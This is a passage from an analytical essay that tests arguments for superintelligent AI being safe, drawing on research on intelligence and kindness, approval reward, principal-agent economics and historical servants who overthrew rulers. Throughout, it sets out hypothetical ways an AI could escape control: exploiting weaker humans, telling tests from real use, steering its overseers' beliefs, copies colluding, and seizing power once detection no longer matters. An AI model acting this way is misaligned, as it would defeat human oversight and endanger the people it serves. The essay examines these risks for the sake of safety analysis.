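One result in the same paper suggests a stronger link. When its author pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation was −.32, which would reduce the 7.6% to about 2%. The author thinks range restriction might have hidden part of the link in the separate studies, but gives more weight to the main analysis because it includes far more studies. Pooling could also have exaggerated the link. If one study's participants had both lower IQs and higher psychopathy scores than another's, combining the two groups would produce a correlation even if neither group had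 one.

Other research suggests a slight positive link between Machiavellianism and intelligence. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that linked the trait to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Kowalski and colleagues also found a positive link, which they attributed to the tactical and analytical skills that go with the trait.

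These studies fit Aaronson's remark that kindliness and intelligence are largely unrelated. They don't test his claim about moral judgment in unfamiliar situations, and someone can score low for manipulativeness without being kind. But they count against the simple version of the argument, that the cleverest people one knows are noticeably nicer because they are clever, and equally against the view that clever people are worse.

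### Cooperation and self-interest

Some experiments do show clever people treating one another better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had the members of each group play games with one another for points. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without consulting, whether to cooperate or defect. Proto and colleagues, in their 2016 working paper, give the payoffs for each round:

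| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the partner does. But each pair played repeatedly, with a chance of stopping after every round, so defecting risked losing the partner's cooperation later. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), both kinds of group cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and declined in the less intelligent ones.

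This could be kindness, but a purely selfish player would also have good reason to cooperate. Suppose that a partner cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round. A player who always cooperates can expect 48/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who always defects gets 50 points in the first round and 25 in each later one, for an expected total of 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when:

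48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

δ ≥ 0.08

Defecting against such a partner gains 2 points now but loses 23 in every later round, so it is a mistake even for someone who cares only about points, unless the game is almost certain to end immediately.

Other results also suggest that the cleverer players were mainly better at pursuing their own interests. Intelligence made a large difference in games with this kind of conflict between a small gain now and a larger loss later. Proto and colleagues had predicted that in games without the conflict, the difference would disappear once players had settled on a good pattern. They compared the errors of less intelligent players to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation only temporarily. If kindness had been the main cause, one would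 expect its effect to last longer.

Some evidence points to more than self-interest. The working paper describes an experiment by Burks and colleagues in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. They played only once, so nobody could earn a reward in later rounds. More intelligent people sent more, and they also returned more to partners who had been generous. Returning money to a stranger one will never deal with again looks like fairness. But their generosity was conditional, since they also returned less when their partners had sent little.

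The condition matters when one side is much weaker. In a follow-up study, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In one version of a different game, where two players benefit from coordinating but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

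A superintelligence would know its partners were less able, and they might have no way to retaliate. If a player in the table could defect every round while the partner had to keep cooperating, the player would earn 50 points a round instead of 48 and lose nothing later. The reasoning that led clever students to cooperate with their equals would then lead a selfish player to exploit the weaker side for as long as the game lasted.

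### Whether learning would improve an AI's goals

Even if Aaronson is right that people generally grow morally wiser as they learn, there would still have to be a reason for an AI to do the same.

In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but say that humans could have been otherwise. They distinguish what a mind wants from what it wants to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it, and reflection helps such a person to quit. An AI might likewise revise its goals, but by its own standards. If its one overriding goal were to make tiny titanium cubes, learning more would make it better at producing them. It would not replace that goal with friendship or justice, because doing so would not yield more cubes.

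The cube example is sound but limited. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to have a mixture of competing drives, and reflection could change the balance among them. They predict that the result would still be strange by human standards. That is a prediction about what training produces, and the example doesn't support it because the AI's desires are stipulated.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in a comment under Aaronson's essay. All of Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. Minds that start out different might also reflect on their values, but they could arrive at different ones, many of them unfriendly to us.

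Another reply is that knowledge helps people pursue goals they already have. A child who takes a classmate's lunch may stop after learning that the classmate went hungry, but only because the child already minds making others miserable. A description of conditions on a slave ship might turn a reader against slavery if the reader cared about suffering. A trader who cared only about profit could use the same description to work out how many captives would survive the voyage. When education seems to improve people's goals, they may often be learning what their existing goals require.

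Aaronson argued that anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis must stop seeing education as a way to make people better. This doesn't follow because, as one commenter answered, human brains may be set up so that learning usually improves people, and that would be a fact about one type of brain. Aaronson conceded much of this, agreeing that someone who believed the thesis could still value education but would first have to ask what the learner wants.

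His better reply was that his claim concerned only the minds that people are likely to build. He expects these minds to learn about the world and about what they ought to do through the same process, as GPT models do. That would be a reason for hope, but the argument now depends on how developers train AI and what it learns from, rather than on intelligence improving the goals of any mind that has it.

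### Minds that discover moral truths

The argument can also rest on moral realism instead of human nature. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, much as it is true that there is no largest prime number. According to this version of the argument, a mind able to discover truths in mathematics and physics would discover moral truths too. It would see that suffering is bad and that paperclips are not worth much, and if it were fully rational, it would act accordingly. Aaronson says he is "just enough of a moral realist" to believe that an AI whose goals included pursuing and applying wisdom would not kill people for the iron in their blood.

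An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the argument more appealing. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He has no facts wrong, yet most people feel he is making a mistake. If reason can show that his preference is mistaken, perhaps it can show the same about a goal such as making paperclips. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. A superintelligence might therefore be irrational in Parfit's sense and still be able to outwit everyone.

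The argument's weakest point is the move from knowing what is good to doing it. Its defenders sometimes compare the paperclip maximizer to a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution. We can imagine such a person, but we wouldn't expect a vastly more intelligent mind to share the error. However, a mind that rejects evolution will make wrong predictions about fossils and bacteria, so it has a reason to correct itself whatever it wants, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't lead to wrong predictions. A paperclip maximizer could even know that its goal was morally worthless and still pursue it.

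Intelligent psychopaths seem to be people of this kind, since they can usually identify what others consider wrong but are unmoved by it. A realist can fairly reply that no human is fully rational, so psychopaths don't show what a perfectly rational mind would do. But then no experience of clever people, good or bad, can settle the matter. The reply also leaves open whether the methods companies use to build AI would produce a perfectly rational mind.

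Even if the argument were sound, it might not protect us. A mind that followed the true morality would spare humanity only if that morality required it. If the true morality required as much happiness as possible, no matter who feels it, a superintelligence might conclude that it should replace humans with beings that are easier to make happy.

### Approval reward

If intelligence does not make people kind, their kindness needs another explanation. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes that much of it comes from an inborn drive to have other people's approval. Byrnes studies how the brain produces motives and what this means for AI safety. He expects future AI to be ruthless and wanted to explain why most people are not.

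Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain learns partly by reinforcement, as some AI systems do. Some things are rewarding from birth, such as food when one is hungry, and others are unpleasant, such as pain. He thinks other people's feelings can also act as rewards. Suppose Ann is talking to her friend Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other. Ann feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if Zoe seems displeased, so she comes to want Zoe to like her and what she does.

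Ann then starts to have the same reaction when Zoe isn't there, because she can imagine what Zoe would think. Byrnes believes that this happens to most people thousands of times a day. He thinks it is so powerful because the reward responds to thoughts and plans as well as to visible behaviour. Even if Ann hides a selfish plan from Zoe, her own brain still reacts to it. So she feels ashamed while planning something that Zoe would despise, and proud of being honest even when nobody could catch her lying. Gradually she comes to want to have desires that the people she admires would approve of.

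A system that learns only from rewards for its observed behaviour would turn out differently. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot is seen following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, and would break them when nobody was looking.

Byrnes calls the human drive "approval reward" and thinks that almost everyone has it, apart from sociopaths and perhaps a few others. That would explain why people's restraint seems so natural to us. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that if we were trying to help some creatures and they strongly disliked how we did it, normal people would say we should try something else. Byrnes agrees that they would, and thinks approval reward is the reason. Societies also depend on it, because if about 99% of people take pride in following the rules and in punishing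 those who don't, they can keep the other 1% in check.

This account fits the wartime cases better than Aaronson's does. Approval reward makes people want to live up to the standards of those they admire, whatever those standards are. Education may have made many people more humane by giving them humane people to admire. The same drive could have made an ambitious young German in 1935 proud to serve the Nazi state.

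It also fits the fact that psychopathy and intelligence are barely linked, since a person could lack the drive and still be very able. Byrnes describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who now runs research at a major American university and sometimes holds a powerful government post. This anecdote is one man's description, but it is a useful reminder that charm and success at work are poor evidence of kindness.

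Whether AI would have anything like approval reward depends on how people build it. Byrnes accepts that today's language models, which learn largely by imitating people, show some signs of it, but he doubts that such models will lead to AI as generally capable as humans. A system that learned mainly by reinforcement would lack it unless its programmers built it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. He does not claim that this makes disaster certain. He thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk stems from different assumptions about whether future systems will have this drive or something similar, and that people on both sides often make these assumptions without noticing.

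The theory still needs direct evidence. Byrnes traces approval reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but these groups are hypothetical. In a companion post, *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that the same circuit produces three other kinds of reward, including sympathy and pleasure at an enemy's suffering. A theory with that many parts can explain a lot of behaviour after the fact, which makes it harder to test.

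It is also hard to explain by approval alone why people began to punish rule-breakers. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Something else must have started the practice, perhaps ordinary anger at people who get in one's way. Approval could then have kept it going.

Readers of the main post asked whether the drive would make an AI safe even if engineers could build it in. One worried that an AI might alter the part of itself that generates the reward, or fool people into approving. Byrnes replied that he had similar strong concerns, but no proof that the idea must fail. Another reader claimed to have done something similar to himself by replacing the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character of his choosing. He said he soon began to take pride in selfish acts, and that the deaths of people he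 loved had barely affected him since. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a way the drive could go wrong that engineers would have to rule out.

An AI with approval reward would also have to care about the approval of humans in particular. People notice whether birds seem frightened or content, but hardly anyone tries to impress them. Byrnes notes that the drive can change whom a person admires, which then changes what the person wants. An AI that came to admire only other AIs could take pride in treating humans badly.

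## The argument from managing people cleverer than oneself

An AI that did not care about human approval might still be safe if humans could manage it, and people already manage employees cleverer than themselves. LeCun made this argument at Nvidia's annual conference in March 2025. He said of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones, that "we're going to be their boss" (Shibu, 2025, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*). He predicted that everyone would have a staff of these systems and added that he liked working with people smarter than himself.

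He had made this argument more fully in an earlier Twitter post, which Futurism reported. He wrote that most people have no trouble leading groups of people smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers who surpass them "individually or collectively". He asked why anyone should then feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

Huang has kept telling the story of his own staff. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, he says that 60 people report directly to him, that they went to better schools than he did and that each knows a field more deeply than he does. "They're all superhuman to me," he says, comparing himself to a dishwasher who somehow sits in the middle and orchestrates them. He concludes that people shouldn't feel anxious as intelligence becomes widely available, which is reassuring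 more about jobs and self-respect than about survival. LeCun, by contrast, clearly uses clever staff as a reason to expect humans to keep control.

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Less able people direct abler ones all the time and stay in charge.
2. They stay in charge by some means other than being cleverer.
3. Those means would also work on a superintelligent AI.
4. So humans will stay in charge of superintelligent AI.

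The first two steps are largely true. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, could not have worked out the physics of the atomic bomb, but he directed the physicists who built it, including several Nobel laureates. Anyone who hires a surgeon or a tax lawyer does something similar on a small scale. These cases show that the cleverer party does not always end up giving the orders.

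Groves's physicists also included Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union, mainly out of communist conviction. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, so if someone had asked Groves in 1945 how he got on with his brilliant staff, he would have counted Fuchs among the successes.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists study these relationships as the principal-agent problem. A principal, like an employer or a patient, wants something done and relies on an agent, like an employee or a doctor, to do it. The agent wants somewhat different things from the principal and knows more about what is going on. In a well-known 1976 paper on companies, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still doesn't do quite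 what the principal would have chosen. Most of that loss comes from ordinary slack work and padded expenses, but the same reasoning applies to betrayal.

Suppose an employee could sell a trade secret. The sale brings a gain of 2 if the firm never finds out. If the firm does find out, the employee keeps nothing from the sale and loses 10, in the form of a job, a fine and a good name. With a probability p of detection:

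expected gain = (1 − p) × 2

expected loss = p × 10

If p is 0.3, the expected gain is 1.4 and the expected loss is 3, so betrayal doesn't pay. If p is 0.01, the expected gain is 1.98 and the expected loss is 0.1, so betrayal pays. The expected gain and loss are equal at p = 2/12, or about 17%. Below that, only the employee's own motives, such as conscience or affection for the firm, could prevent betrayal.

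An employer could try to make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, but at p = 0.01 the loss would need to exceed 198, nearly twenty times the original 10, to deter the sale. A bigger prize also makes betrayal harder to deter. Even at p = 0.3, the sale is worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 4.3.

In the well-policed firm, where p is 0.3, an honest employee and a completely selfish one behave the same way. Good conduct there is therefore not evidence that the staff are loyal (its likelihood ratio is 1). The boss learns that the controls work, but very little about what the same people would do without them.

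A superintelligence could weaken the controls because the chance of detection depends on how good the agent is at hiding things compared with how good the checker is at finding them. Employers deal with this among humans by hiring auditors as clever as the accountants, but they can't do that if the AI is cleverer than every auditor. Shibu notes that OpenAI researchers called overseeing systems much smarter than their overseers "a core challenge" of superintelligence.

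The example assumes that the employee is self-interested, but defenders of the argument deny that AI will be. Forlini reports LeCun as saying that the AI agents behind the incidents of 2026 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". According to The Decoder, he also expects that survival and reproduction won't be an AI's primary goals and that developers won't design it to fight humans for resources. An AI with no aims except its owner's would gain nothing from betrayal, so the 2 in the example would become 0 and the likelihood of detection wouldn't matter.

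Developers may manage to build an AI with no ambitions of its own. But its safety would then come from its design, and the stories about staff would no longer support the argument. Bosses succeed with employees who do have ambitions of their own, so their success is not evidence that anyone can build an agent without them. The arithmetic also doesn't require the agent to be selfish in the everyday sense, because the gain of 2 can stand for progress towards any goal that the principal doesn't share. Fuchs, for example, wanted neither money nor power, but Groves's security officers still had good reason to worry about him.

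### Whether an employer's controls would bind an AI

Dismissal is the obvious way to control an employee, and Huang has recently experienced it himself. *Nvidia's Huang Ousted by Board in Move That Roils AI Economy* (King, 2026) reported his removal on 12 November, while *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026) describes a resignation. Huang said he would be "honored" to return if the board allowed it, and the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Within a week it had changed its mind, and *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) reported his return on 23 November. The board could remove the best-known manager in the industry because staff, banks and courts would all have accepted its decision. Whatever made the board reverse course, dismissal is a weaker threat when an employer badly needs the employee.

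Switching off an AI is in some ways easier than firing a person, since the owner doesn't have to give it notice and can retrain it instead. The threat of being switched off wouldn't deter an AI that had no preference for staying on, but switching it off would still stop it. To do that, someone has to notice the problem in time and control every computer running a copy. Switching it off also does much more harm once hospitals and banks depend on it.

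Pay gives employees something to lose. Some economists think firms pay above the going rate partly for this reason, which would raise the 10 in the example. An AI has no living expenses. Its owner might offer something else, perhaps computing time for a project of the AI's own, but would have to know what the AI wanted and offer more than it could take for itself.

Courts can imprison an employee who steals, but not an AI, and a fine wouldn't deter a system that owns nothing. They can make the developer pay for the damage, which gives the developer a good reason to be careful, but this deters the AI only if the developer manages to make it careful too.

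Reputation restrains people who will need someone's trust later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players did better by cooperating because there would probably be further rounds, and an employee who hopes for another job has a similar incentive. An AI that cheated customers would lose them, so an AI with the goal of staying in use would have a reason to behave well for now. It would no longer have that reason if it got the chance to take permanent control, because it would not need customers afterward.

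Employees also watch one another, and Huang relies on this heavily. He told Fridman that he holds no one-to-one meetings with his 60 direct reports. Experts in memory, optics and processors all listen to a discussion about cooling, and any of them can object that the plan won't work for the power supply. A boss who couldn't spot the flaw can rely on someone else in the room to do it. AI systems could check one another in the same way, and this seems the most promising practice to borrow from human management. It would work best with systems that different developers had trained by different methods, because copies of one model share its flaws. LeCun's remark about staff who are smarter "collectively" leaves out how hard it is for dozens of people with separate careers to conspire, which might be much easier for copies of one AI that shared a goal.

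Human bodies set limits too. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. An AI doesn't need sleep and has no single body that anyone could guard or arrest. It does need chips and electricity, which people currently supply. That dependence restrains it and could last a long time, but it would shrink as machines took over more of the work in factories and power stations.

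Loyalty can remain when the other controls fail. Many employees would not sell the trade secret even at p = 0.01, because they like their colleagues or would be ashamed of themselves. LeCun wants developers to build an equivalent into AI, and wrote in the same Twitter post that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit". When readers objected that talk of inborn submission had once been used to justify slavery, he replied that hierarchies plainly exist among humans but that no preordained natural hierarchy does. The objection was about people and doesn't settle whether the plan would work for machines. That depends on how well developers can shape a system's motives, and a manager who hires adults with motives already formed has no experience of doing that.

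Huang's own management style depends heavily on loyalty and shared understanding. He told Fridman that he deliberately leaves his instructions incomplete so that 43,000 people can improve on what he imagined. This works because they have a fair idea of what he would welcome and mostly want to provide it. An AI given the same instructions might understand what he would welcome, but it would also have to want to provide it.

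Developers do have some controls that employers lack. They can put a model through the same staged temptation a thousand times, inspect its internal workings and restore an earlier version. 龙's *黄仁勋发声* reports that Huang appealed to this kind of control at a conference in September 2026, saying that a company may let AI improve itself internally but has to evaluate and test the product before release. That is a better argument than the one from his experience of managing staff, because it is about AI. It is weaker if the system can tell a test from real use. Employers face a mild version of this problem, since staff on probation know they are on probation.

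### Specialists and generalists

Each of Huang's 60 experts surpasses him in one field. The memory expert may know little about optics, and probably none of them is better than Huang at running Nvidia. The arrangement lasts in large part because he supplies something the experts need, so they would be worse off if they got rid of him.

A superintelligence in the sense used here would also be better than Jensen Huang at running Nvidia. LeCun accepts this premise, since The Decoder quotes him as having "no doubt" that AI will eventually surpass humans in every domain they can handle. Those domains include management, which involves judging people, noticing when an expert is bluffing and deciding whom to trust, the skills a boss would need to keep such a system in check.

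Persuasion is another. Huang described to Fridman how he prepares people for a big decision, such as buying the networking company Mellanox. Often he has already made up his mind, and he uses every new piece of outside information to shape what others believe, so that when he announces the plan they wonder why it took him so long. "I'm doing that with my board," he said. There is nothing sinister about this, and good executives probably all do it, but the board is Huang's boss. An AI better at it than Huang could get its human bosses to approve its plans while they sincerely believed they were in charge.

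Huang would answer that intelligence is not what put him in charge of cleverer people. He defined it for Fridman as perceiving, understanding, reasoning and planning, and credited his success to other things, such as determination and a tolerance for pain. He may well be right about his own career. But determination would keep humans in charge of AI only if AI lacked it or an equivalent, and developers are working hard to build agents that keep going when a task gets difficult. He also doubts that a chip will ever get nervous, but nervousness is one of the things that stop an employee from taking the trade secret.

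In September 2026 Huang used "superintelligence" in an even narrower sense. According to 龙, he said that a self-driving car doesn't need to make him an omelette and is already superintelligent within its narrow domain, with a tenth as many accidents as human drivers. Systems like that do resemble his 60 experts. If companies built only such systems and left the coordination to people, the comparison with a boss and staff would be much stronger. The researcher Eric Drexler described a similar plan in 2019, with many bounded AI services instead of one general agent. But customers also want an AI that does the coordinating.

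Alexandr Wang, now AI chief at LeCun's former employer, Meta, draws the opposite conclusion about general systems. He wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang's difficulty in imagining this doesn't prove it impossible, but Huang's staff, unlike the superintelligence Wang describes, don't surpass Huang in every field.

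### Servants who displaced their masters

Clever subordinates have sometimes taken over. The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, left the running of their household to an official called the mayor of the palace. Over several generations the mayors took control of the government and the army too. In the seventh century one mayor, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne, and his enemies had him killed. Pippin the Short, a later mayor, had better support. In 751, with the pope's approval, he deposed Childeric III, sent him to a monastery and became king, founding the Carolingian dynasty.

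Detection, which the trade-secret example treats as the danger, matters only if someone can then impose the penalty. By 751 nobody in the kingdom could punish Pippin, so he did not need to hide anything. An agent strong enough to win openly faces a loss close to zero even if detection is certain (p = 1).

In Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub tried to instil loyalty from the start. He bought boys and young men as slaves and had them trained as soldiers devoted to him, known as mamluks. They served him well. In 1250, soon after his death, they killed his son and heir, who had threatened their position, and mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517. Enslaved soldiers had grievances that an AI may never have, so the case does not predict how an AI would behave. But it does show that loyalty to one master, even after years of deliberate training, may not extend to his successor.

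Many very able ministers remained subordinate to their rulers. Otto von Bismarck dominated German politics for decades, but the young emperor Wilhelm II was still able to force him out in 1890. The army had sworn its oath to the emperor, and Bismarck had no troops of his own.

Nobody has a full list of rulers and their advisers, so we can't work out how often the advisers win. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War lost it in a coup, usually to soldiers or other insiders. That figure leaves out dictators who stayed in power, so it doesn't measure a given dictator's risk of a coup, and the plotters were not necessarily cleverer than the man they removed. In ordinary companies, by contrast, staff almost never try to seize the firm by force.

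The most likely reason for the contrast is that a company has courts and police above it, and a king or dictator does not. An engineer who locked Huang out of the building would face the California authorities. Humanity as a whole would have no higher authority to call on if it employed a superintelligence, so its position would be closer to Childeric's than to Huang's. LeCun could reply that Pippin wanted to rule and that AI will have no such drive, but that is his separate argument about dominance. Without that argument, the experience of bosses in countries governed by law is poor evidence of how humanity would fare with a superintelligence.

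Small risks of a permanent loss also add up. If each ruler in a dynasty has a 2% chance of permanently losing the throne to a servant, the chance that the dynasty loses it within 30 rulers is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Most of those rulers could still have said truthfully that their officials gave them no trouble.

The rulers and managers who tell such stories are also a selected group. LeCun's examples are political, business and military leaders, which excludes those who lost their positions when their staff took over. The best-known description of the last Merovingians comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne. He portrayed them as long-haired figureheads who travelled by ox-cart and gave ambassadors the answers others had taught them. Historians suspect him of exaggerating, since he owed his career to the family that replaced them.

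## The argument that intelligence brings people little power

Some people accept that an AI might want power but doubt that intelligence would be enough to get it. They find history like Pippin the Short's reassuring. Nobody knows how clever he was, but he had soldiers, allies and the pope's approval when he took the Frankish throne.

Maciej Cegłowski, who told the story of the idle roommate, also gave several examples of the limits of intelligence in his talk on Idle Words. In one, Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into its carrier. However hard he thinks about what cats want, he can't get it inside if it refuses. Cegłowski expected people to object that Hawking was disabled, and replied that an AI would also begin without a body, on a server, and would have to persuade people to do things. He then replaced Hawking with Einstein, whom he described as burly. Einstein could grab the cat,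 but he would be using strength rather than intelligence, and he might still fail. The last example was a campaign in the 1930s in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out emus to help struggling farmers, but failed because the birds scattered.

People often say something similar about universities. One reader of the online magazine The Argument wrote in a discussion with other readers that many academics are much cleverer than the people who run the country but get hardly any advantage from their intelligence.

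These examples all support the claim that intelligence does little to help anyone get their way. If that also holds for minds much cleverer than any human, a superintelligence could not take control even if it tried. The argument would fail if intelligence brings people more power than the examples suggest, or if it brings people little power but would bring an AI a great deal.

### Who ends up in charge

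*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership, or .27 after a statistical correction. The link is real, but other factors account for most of the differences between leaders. With a correlation of .27, someone cleverer than 98% of people would on average be a better leader than only about 70% of people. The link was stronger in studies that measured how clever people seemed to others than in studies that used written tests.

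Sweden has unusually good data on who holds power, because for decades nearly every young man took the army's ability tests at about 18. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to election records. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average man scored 5.1. Unsuccessful candidates for local councils averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7, which is 0.84 standard deviations, or about 13 IQ points, above the average man. Family background explains only part of the gap, since politicians clearly outscored their brothers.

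The remark about academics is true in Sweden too. The 2011 figures put members of parliament slightly lower, at 6.4, and university economists averaged 7.0 and doctors 7.4. The economists scored lower than the politicians on leadership, which army psychologists rated separately after an interview.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) was cleverer than 83% of men. So the cleverest 17% of men supplied half of these chief executives and were about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. But the study's figures imply there were about 150 of these chief executives, so only about one in 3,000 of the cleverest 17% was among them.

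Someone could therefore know hundreds of brilliant men and none who ran anything large, even in a country where brilliance made a man five times as likely to do so. Top jobs are so rare that a person's clever acquaintances would be almost as likely to hold none of them if intelligence helped a great deal as if it didn't help at all. Comparing the people who hold those jobs with everyone else, as the Swedish researchers did, would be more informative.

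Intelligence was also far from sufficient. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, height and the psychologists' score for qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. Men in lower management who had a better combination than the median large-company chief executive outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. Experience, connections and luck may account for much of the difference between these men and the chief executives.

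Being very clever may even make it harder to win people over. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 mid-level managers and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. About eight colleagues, mostly subordinates, anonymously rated each manager's leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The paper also mentions research on US presidents, in which the most brilliant seemed to perform best in office but won their elections by the narrowest margins.

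These ratings measure how good the managers seemed rather than what they achieved, and 171 people is a small sample for locating a peak. In the theory behind the study, the peak is also about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, so a cleverer group would favour a cleverer leader. Adams and colleagues looked for a similar turning point in the pay of Swedish chief executives and found none, even when they looked separately at the top 1% in cognitive ability. Extreme intelligence may make a manager harder to follow without making him less valuable to shareholders.

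### Range restriction

People who judge the value of intelligence by their colleagues also face the problem of range restriction. If a law firm hires only graduates with top marks, its lawyers differ little in ability. Stamina or charm may then decide who becomes a partner, and the lawyers may conclude that intelligence hardly matters.

Statisticians can often correct for it. Let r be the correlation in the sample, and let u be the standard deviation of ability in the whole population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. The correlation R in the whole population is then:

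R = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Suppose the correlation between ability and success in the firm is 0.20, and ability varies half as much there as in the population, so that u = 2:

R = 0.40 / √(1 + 0.04 × 3) = 0.40 / √1.12 ≈ 0.38

The formula assumes that a given difference in ability makes the same average difference to success everywhere, and that other influences on success vary as much outside the firm as inside. Inside the firm, ability accounts for 0.04 of the variance in success and everything else for 0.96. Doubling the spread of ability multiplies its contribution by four, to 0.16, and leaves the 0.96 unchanged. Ability then accounts for 0.16 out of 1.12, or about 14%, and the correlation between ability and success is the square root of that, 0.38.

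Judge and colleagues corrected their figure from .21 to .27, which is about what the formula gives if ability varied three-quarters as much in their samples as in the population. A lawyer who sees only a weak link between intelligence and success at work should likewise expect a stronger one among people in general. The formula is less reliable when employers also select for something else. If a firm hires people who are either very clever or very charming, its cleverest staff will tend to be less charming than the rest, which could completely hide the value of intelligence.

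### Beyond the human range

The correction cannot be applied to a superintelligence. It requires knowing how much ability varies in the population, and it assumes that the effect of ability stays steady across that range. Psychologists can measure the variation and check the assumption for humans because they have tested people of all abilities, but nobody has tested a group that includes superintelligences.

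IQ scores don't help, because they only rank people against one another. Only about one person in 76 billion, many times the number of people alive, would have an IQ of 200, and an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

The studies of people also point in opposite directions when extended far enough. The Swedish pay data suggest that more intelligence always brings more reward. The curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted to their ratings would put a leader with an IQ of 200 about ten standard deviations below the peak, which is absurd. Both can describe people well and still be useless as forecasts about a superintelligence, just as precise measurements of how water expands between 20 and 90 degrees would not predict that it boils.

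People who are worried about AI also extrapolate too confidently. One reader of The Argument responded to the point about academics that the gaps between people are small. The reader said someone with an IQ of 130 may not plan better than someone with 120, but almost certainly plans better than someone with 80. That is fair, but the reader also thought it obvious that a vastly more intelligent machine could outsmart everyone, and a comparison between people with IQs of 80 and 130 isn't evidence of that.

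The journalist Kelsey Piper uses an example with a larger gap in intelligence in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Small children who try to trick their parents don't know what will give them away, such as superglue on the floor and on their hands. She thinks human plans to trap a superintelligence look much the same. But parents are also bigger than their children, hold the money and own the house, so her example doesn't show how much of their control comes from planning. A reader replied that their own five-year-old couldn't trick them, but had no such advantage over the family's cats despite being much cleverer.

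A better approach is to ask what holds clever people back, and whether it would hold back an AI. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the theory behind the leadership study. He argued that followers struggle to understand a leader who is far cleverer than they are, and that even cleverer rivals can find fault with the leader's ideas. A superintelligence would have no cleverer human rivals, though it might have rivals among other AIs.

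An AI might not lose its audience either. Simonton assumed that leaders don't simplify what they say, because some listeners would find it condescending and others unsophisticated. An AI can talk to millions of people separately and explain the same plan to each at a different level. In Simonton's theory, without the problems of comprehension and rivals, influence keeps rising with intelligence, though by less and less. The theory is about human groups, but it suggests that the peak at 120 depends on conditions an AI may not face.

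### Who controls cats and emus

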